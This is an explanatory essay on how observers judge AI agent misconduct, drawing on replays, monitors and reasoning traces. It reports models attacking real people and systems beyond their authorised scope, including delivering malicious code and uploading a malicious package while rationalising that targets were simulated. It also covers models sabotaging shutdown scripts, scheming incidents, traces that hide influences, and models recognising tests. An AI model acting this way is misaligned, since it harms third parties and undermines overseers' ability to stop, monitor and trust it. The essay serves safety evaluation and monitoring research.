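When Mythos 5 did say that the maintainer was simulated, many of its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reason that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, given in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this to show that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it is about as likely to be there whether the maintainer is human or simulated. By Bayes' rule, finding it should barely change anyone's confidence.

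Other reasons were circular. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, and that such a solution could hardly depend on a stranger. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fictional, although the model was running in 2026.

Every model in this comparison gave some invalid reasons, but Mythos 5 gave the most, even though it was more capable than some of the others. All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a careless reasoner should sometimes err in the other direction. The researchers therefore suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task. They suggest that training may have rewarded such reasoning, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

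One-sided errors might also occur because a model that met many simulated exercises in training expects every odd situation to be one, whether or not that helps with its task. Another replay could test this by making the task solvable only if the maintainer is real. A model with motivated reasoning should then start finding reasons to believe the maintainer is real, while one with a fixed expectation should still conclude that everything is simulated.

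### Which models start an attack

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was an isolated case. In each, a model had a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping short |
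|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

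Someone who saw only their actions would rate GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 equally safe. Their reasoning traces, to the extent they can be trusted, suggest otherwise. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it couldn't see how to succeed, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go further. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because its reasoning reached the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

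### Anthropic's own replays

Anthropic had already used the same method on other incidents. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them. The three cases Anthropic replayed had different explanations.

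The first involved Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly saying the repository was simulated. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each computer response in isolation were also much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic takes this as a sign of biased reasoning, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the copies had not read the prompt saying there was no internet access.

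Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Misreading the scope therefore explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, although the model had hardly tried to check whether the company was in scope.

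In the third case, an unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the internet was real. An observer with only the original record would have credited the model for stopping. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in that record, it continued the attack in most runs, so stopping may have been luck.

These results led Anthropic to withdraw its July claim that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

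Anthropic published its October assessment of the AISI incident on the same day as AISI's report. The two groups had shared findings but used different methods. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the malicious package case. It thought Mythos 5 had strayed slightly less far from its task this time, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

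### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

The two organisations differ on why newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want, may have contributed. Its September assessment gives some direct evidence for this. When researchers added more of this training, models reasoned in a less biased way on an evaluation that was not used in the training.

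Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't rule out another explanation, which is that the newer models recognised the test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment. Newer Anthropic models did this much more often.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. For recognition alone to bring the overall rate down to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5% of the scenarios. This is possible, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but it seems unlikely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives Anthropic's own estimates from a different set of tests. In 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model was treating the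 situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. Both rates are far below 99.5%, so some of the improvement in AISI's scenarios is probably real.

It is hard to tell how much of a replay's result would carry over to other situations. In Anthropic's replication of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved comparably badly about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs, but they often continued the attack in AISI's replays of the original incident. The situation a tester chooses can evidently change a model's rate of harmful behaviour by a factor of 30 or more.

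As cheema points out, Anthropic reports how often its latest model recognises a test but gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A developer could estimate the effect by replaying the same situation with the signs of a test removed and comparing how often the behaviour occurs in each version. The comparison will underestimate the effect if any signs remain, and a model may notice signs that the researchers overlooked.

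Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. An attack on a simulated target harms nobody, and a model that correctly concludes its surroundings are simulated might not attack a real one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were made up, which was true. AISI therefore left the model out of the comparisons based on the original incident. The attacks were still outside the model's instructions, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) treats them as a warning.

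Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They have good reason to, because Mythos 5 said the same thing while it was attacking a real person. If a model attacks whenever it concludes that its target is simulated, and is sometimes wrong, its attacks in simulations are some evidence of the danger it poses outside them.

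### The shutdown-resistance dispute

An earlier dispute concerned a single edit to a prompt. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100.

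Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation. The prompt included instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but didn't specify which mattered more. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that it resisted to finish the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore reran the experiment with a prompt that gave priority to allowing the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

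This is good evidence that the unclear instruction mattered, but it doesn't show that the models had no wish to keep running. A model with a weak wish to keep running might also obey a clear enough order. A more informative test would leave the model with no unfinished work, because an agent that only wants to complete its task would then have no reason to resist shutdown.

Palisade replied with a larger set of experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025). Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when told not to interfere, in one condition 97% of the time. Clearer and stronger instructions generally reduced the sabotage, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect. Wording that evoked self-preservation also affected how often it happened. Unclear priorities alone don't explain that, though a model might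 be playing a familiar role from science fiction. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Palisade had proposed that training might reward models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions, which resembles AISI's later hypothesis about Mythos 5. They differed mainly over how worried to be. If a model resists being stopped only because it is trying to finish its task, a better prompt may fix the problem for that task. But an operator who needs to stop an agent in an emergency can't count on having written the right prompt beforehand.

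### Incidents that nobody can replay

Most people who catch an AI agent misbehaving have a screenshot but no way to rerun the agent. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such evidence from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. One language model filtered about 3.4 million posts down to 183,420, and a second scored these from 0 to 9. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents scoring 5 or more.

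To score 5, a post needed clear evidence, such as a transcript, and an explanation related to scheming had to be more plausible than a mundane one. The scoring model had instructions to assume a mundane error when it was unsure whether the behaviour was scheming or an error. On a sample of 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

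Most incidents, 516 of them, received the lowest qualifying score of 5. One scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming the human maintainer who rejected the code. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not been designed to produce such behaviour.

Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that increased discussion does not fully explain the rise. Incidents could still have risen because more people are using agents, rather than because each agent has become more likely to misbehave.

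The rule makes the count cautious, but it doesn't specify how likely each explanation was to begin with. The disk agent, for example, read the log folder before deleting it. If its user had started with three equally likely explanations, the probability of hostility would now be 59%, and the deletion might qualify. If the user had started with a 2% probability of hostility, it would now be about 4%, and the same post would be recorded as an error.

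Assuming by default that an agent's harmful action was a mistake also favours an agent that supplies its own excuse. A screenshot of Mythos 5 saying the maintainer was simulated would have looked like evidence of an honest mistake. Replays were needed to show that correcting the mistake didn't stop the attack.

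## What an observer gains from reading the agent's reasoning

Many people can read an agent's reasoning trace, though few can replay the agent. The trace may reveal a belief or aim that an observer couldn't infer from the action alone. How much it adds depends on what the observer wants to know.

### Judging with and without the trace

Developers measure the benefit with monitors, usually language models that read the record of another model's work and flag misconduct. They test monitors on the same cases, showing them only the actions, only the reasoning trace, or the full record. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call the improvement from reading the trace "uplift". OpenAI has published such comparisons since GPT-5.4 Thinking, building on its study *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind also reports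 all three conditions, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning. The companies use different tasks and metrics, so their results are hard to compare.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse with actions alone than with the trace or the whole record. Looped models repeat some of their internal computation before producing each token. In several tasks, the prompt contained a cue that could influence the answer, and the "action" was the answer. As the number of loops rose, some answers became shorter and no longer showed how they depended on the cue, while the traces still did. A disk agent's commands leave a fuller record than a short answer does, so the gap could be smaller there.

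The reasoning trace is useful when the verdict depends on what the agent believed or wanted. If the standard concerns only what the agent did, its actions and instructions are enough. For example, they can establish that the disk agent broke a rule against deleting audit logs, or that the only copy is gone.

Suppose the agent deletes the log folder without reading it, and the observer puts the probability of hostility at 39%, error at 39% and indifference at 22%. The agent writes in its trace, "This is a backup, so the originals must be elsewhere." Assume, for illustration, that a mistaken agent would write this 80% of the time, an indifferent one 10% and a hostile one 5%. The probability of error then rises to 88%, and that of hostility falls to about 6%. But if a hostile agent would write the same remark as an excuse 60% of the time, the probability of error is 55% and that of hostility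 is 41%. In that case the observer learns rather little from the trace, and the deletion still broke the rule.

### Legibility, coverage and faithfulness

A trace can fail as evidence because nobody can follow it, it leaves out steps, or it describes reasoning that didn't produce the action. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a trace's legibility and coverage separately, from 0 to 4. A trace is legible if a person with the user's language skills can follow it. It has full coverage if it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. A complete proof in a language the user can't read therefore scores 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

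A trace is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. Suppose the disk agent writes, "I need 2 GB, any folder of that size will do, and this one comes first." Anyone can read this, and the steps are enough to reach the deletion. But the trace is unfaithful if the agent chose the folder because it wanted the log gone.

Emmons and colleagues used a language model as the grader, after checking that its scores fell when they garbled traces or removed steps. Five models from 2025 scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The researchers used only hard problems that the models had solved. A model that solves a hard problem must have done the reasoning somewhere, but it may answer an easy problem first and justify the answer afterwards. Choosing a folder to delete is easy, so these scores are weak evidence about the disk agent's trace.

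They did not try to measure faithfulness, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Researchers can test for it indirectly, and Davies and Bearman recommend several tests because each detects a different failure:

- Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the trace acknowledges it. This can expose a justification written after the fact.
- Alter or remove part of the trace, and check whether the answer gets worse. If it doesn't, the model may not have needed the reasoning it wrote.
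- Reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

The high scores from 2025 may not hold for newer models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, and could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind also called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its traces were still legible, which suggests that traces can become less informative while staying readable.

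Outsiders may not get the reasoning trace at all. When Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) requested reasoning from several models for *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, GPT-5.4 returned encrypted text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries. A summary can omit the real reason even if the trace includes it.

### Hints that the answer leaves out

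In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning mentions an influence that its answer omits. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key. For the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option the hint suggested, he searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized".

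| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace does not | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The percentages are shares of the 10,506 cases. Among the 9,222 cases in which the trace mentioned the hint, the answer omitted it in 63.1%. Someone reading only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in about 33% of all cases, and someone reading only the traces in about 88%.

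The 11.8% with no mention anywhere may overstate how often a hint changes an answer without being mentioned. A model sometimes picks a wrong answer without relying on the hint, and Young counts it as influenced whenever that answer matches the hint. Keyword searches also miss paraphrases, but they can match ordinary uses of words such as "source" and "pattern".

The sample includes only cases in which the model followed the hint, which is a more serious limit for an observer. A model might instead write "the professor says B, but that is wrong" and then answer correctly. Without knowing how often this happens, the observer can't tell how strongly a mention of the professor suggests that the model deferred to him.

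A model's answer can omit a hint for reasons other than concealment. The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and many answers from the models with high rates were just a letter, with no explanation. Young suspects that training which rewards only the final answer teaches models to leave out how they reached it.

Some answers were actively misleading, though. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged evidence for one option in its trace, but in its answer it defended the hinted option with a mechanism that was not in the trace. The disk agent could give an equally plausible story about duplicates if asked why it deleted the log, much as Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that its target was simulated.

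### Moral performance and moral competence

Even a full and honest trace doesn't show whether the agent is responding to moral considerations or only repeating the way people talk about them. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem, because a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read without doing any itself.

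For example, a disk agent might spare every audit log because people rely on the records, or because it has learned to avoid folders with "log" in the name. It behaves the same way in both cases until someone renames a log folder "backup_copy", which an agent that goes by the name might then delete. Knowing the agent's reason therefore helps an observer predict what it will do, even if the observer thinks reasons don't affect whether an action is permissible. In a passage quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

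They describe two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, so a model may get a case right while responding to the wrong feature. People across the world also hold different moral views, so there may be no single set of right answers to test a model against. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that one model can argue from several incompatible moral positions. A good argument in one conversation is therefore weak evidence that the model has a stable moral outlook.

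### Tests that probe the reasons

One way to test a model's competence is to make it find the relevant facts itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public and six models to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. Hundreds of other people then compared pairs of responses without having to agree with the verdicts.

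On 12 scenarios from published collections, every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. The fitted scores imply that assessors preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features over one from a member of the public about 53% of the time on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

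All six models are now obsolete, and 12 scenarios is a small sample. Published cases also leave out irrelevant details, so a model doesn't have to pick out the relevant ones itself. A model that can explain well why nobody should delete the only copy of an audit log may still fail to identify such a copy among several hundred folders.

Another test is to challenge the model's argument. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and collected both the reasoning before each verdict and the justification after it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument in each text and asked the critical questions that apply to that type. For an argument from consequences, these might include how likely the consequences are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were also among the nine models, then scored whether the claims in each defence were believable, relevant and sufficient.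 When the two judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed, the researchers decided.

Most models defended themselves well, and Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which predicts that a model's argument will collapse under questioning, fails for these dilemmas. But a good defence of a decision doesn't show that the decision was made for the reasons given. The type of argument differed between the reasoning and the justification on 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much weight the models gave to consequences.

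A third approach compares the justification with the choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Language models sorted the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of responses, compared with roughly 20% for human adults.

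Some models gave justifications from the top two stages for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. They call this "moral decoupling". It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Across all the models, justifications and choices mostly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the name suggests, because Kohlberg's stages classify a person's reasons, not their choice. In one dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife, and people can defend either choice with universal principles. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to say. The disk agent is a clearer test. If it writes that nobody should delete records without checking for copies, and then deletes the log without checking, its action contradicts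 its stated reason under any theory of moral development.

### What people who grant permission look at

People supervising an agent often won't read every line of its trace, though an automated monitor can. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. To check an agent's work, 73.9% reviewed its changes and 67.0% looked at its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps.

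Of the 107 respondents asked about permissions, only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Time pressure, fatigue or too much information led 42.1% to cut short or skip their review of the reasoning. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so carelessness may be more common than they suggest.

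Many respondents relied on a quick check of the file named in the request (31.8%) or of the command or title (25.2%). Such checks would catch a request to delete "audit_log" but not one to delete "backup_copy". Respondents took more care when the stakes seemed higher: 76.6% paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% were less willing to allow deletions than other actions.

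An approval is therefore poor evidence that the user wanted the action, or even knew what it was. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. In the disk agent's request, the line "no other copy found" would probably help a hurried user more than several pages of reasoning.

### What internal activations could add

When neither the trace nor the answer mentions an influence, the model's activations may still contain evidence of it, so Young suggests monitoring them. He cites work by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, who trained probes, simple programs that predict something about a model from its activations. They found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding. A probe might show that the disk agent had chosen the log folder before it wrote anything about duplicates.

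Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, as Freire and colleagues point out. They describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its activations. When Li and colleagues changed that representation, the model's behaviour changed, which is evidence that the model was using it.

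A researcher could try the same with the disk agent by training a probe to find the activations that seem to represent "these files are duplicates", changing those activations, and checking whether the agent still deletes the folder. Training the probe would require examples in which the agent's belief was already known. If every folder of duplicates in those examples had "backup" in its name, the probe might detect the word instead of the belief. Changing the activations could then alter the agent's choice for the wrong reason, so the researcher would have to repeat the test with misleading folder names.

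Even a successful experiment would show only that this belief affected the deletion. The agent might also have wanted the log gone. Moral competence is even harder to establish, because it involves many considerations and how the model weighs them. Henselmans and colleagues judge that current methods can trace some causes inside smaller models, but can't confirm that a verdict is based on morally relevant considerations.
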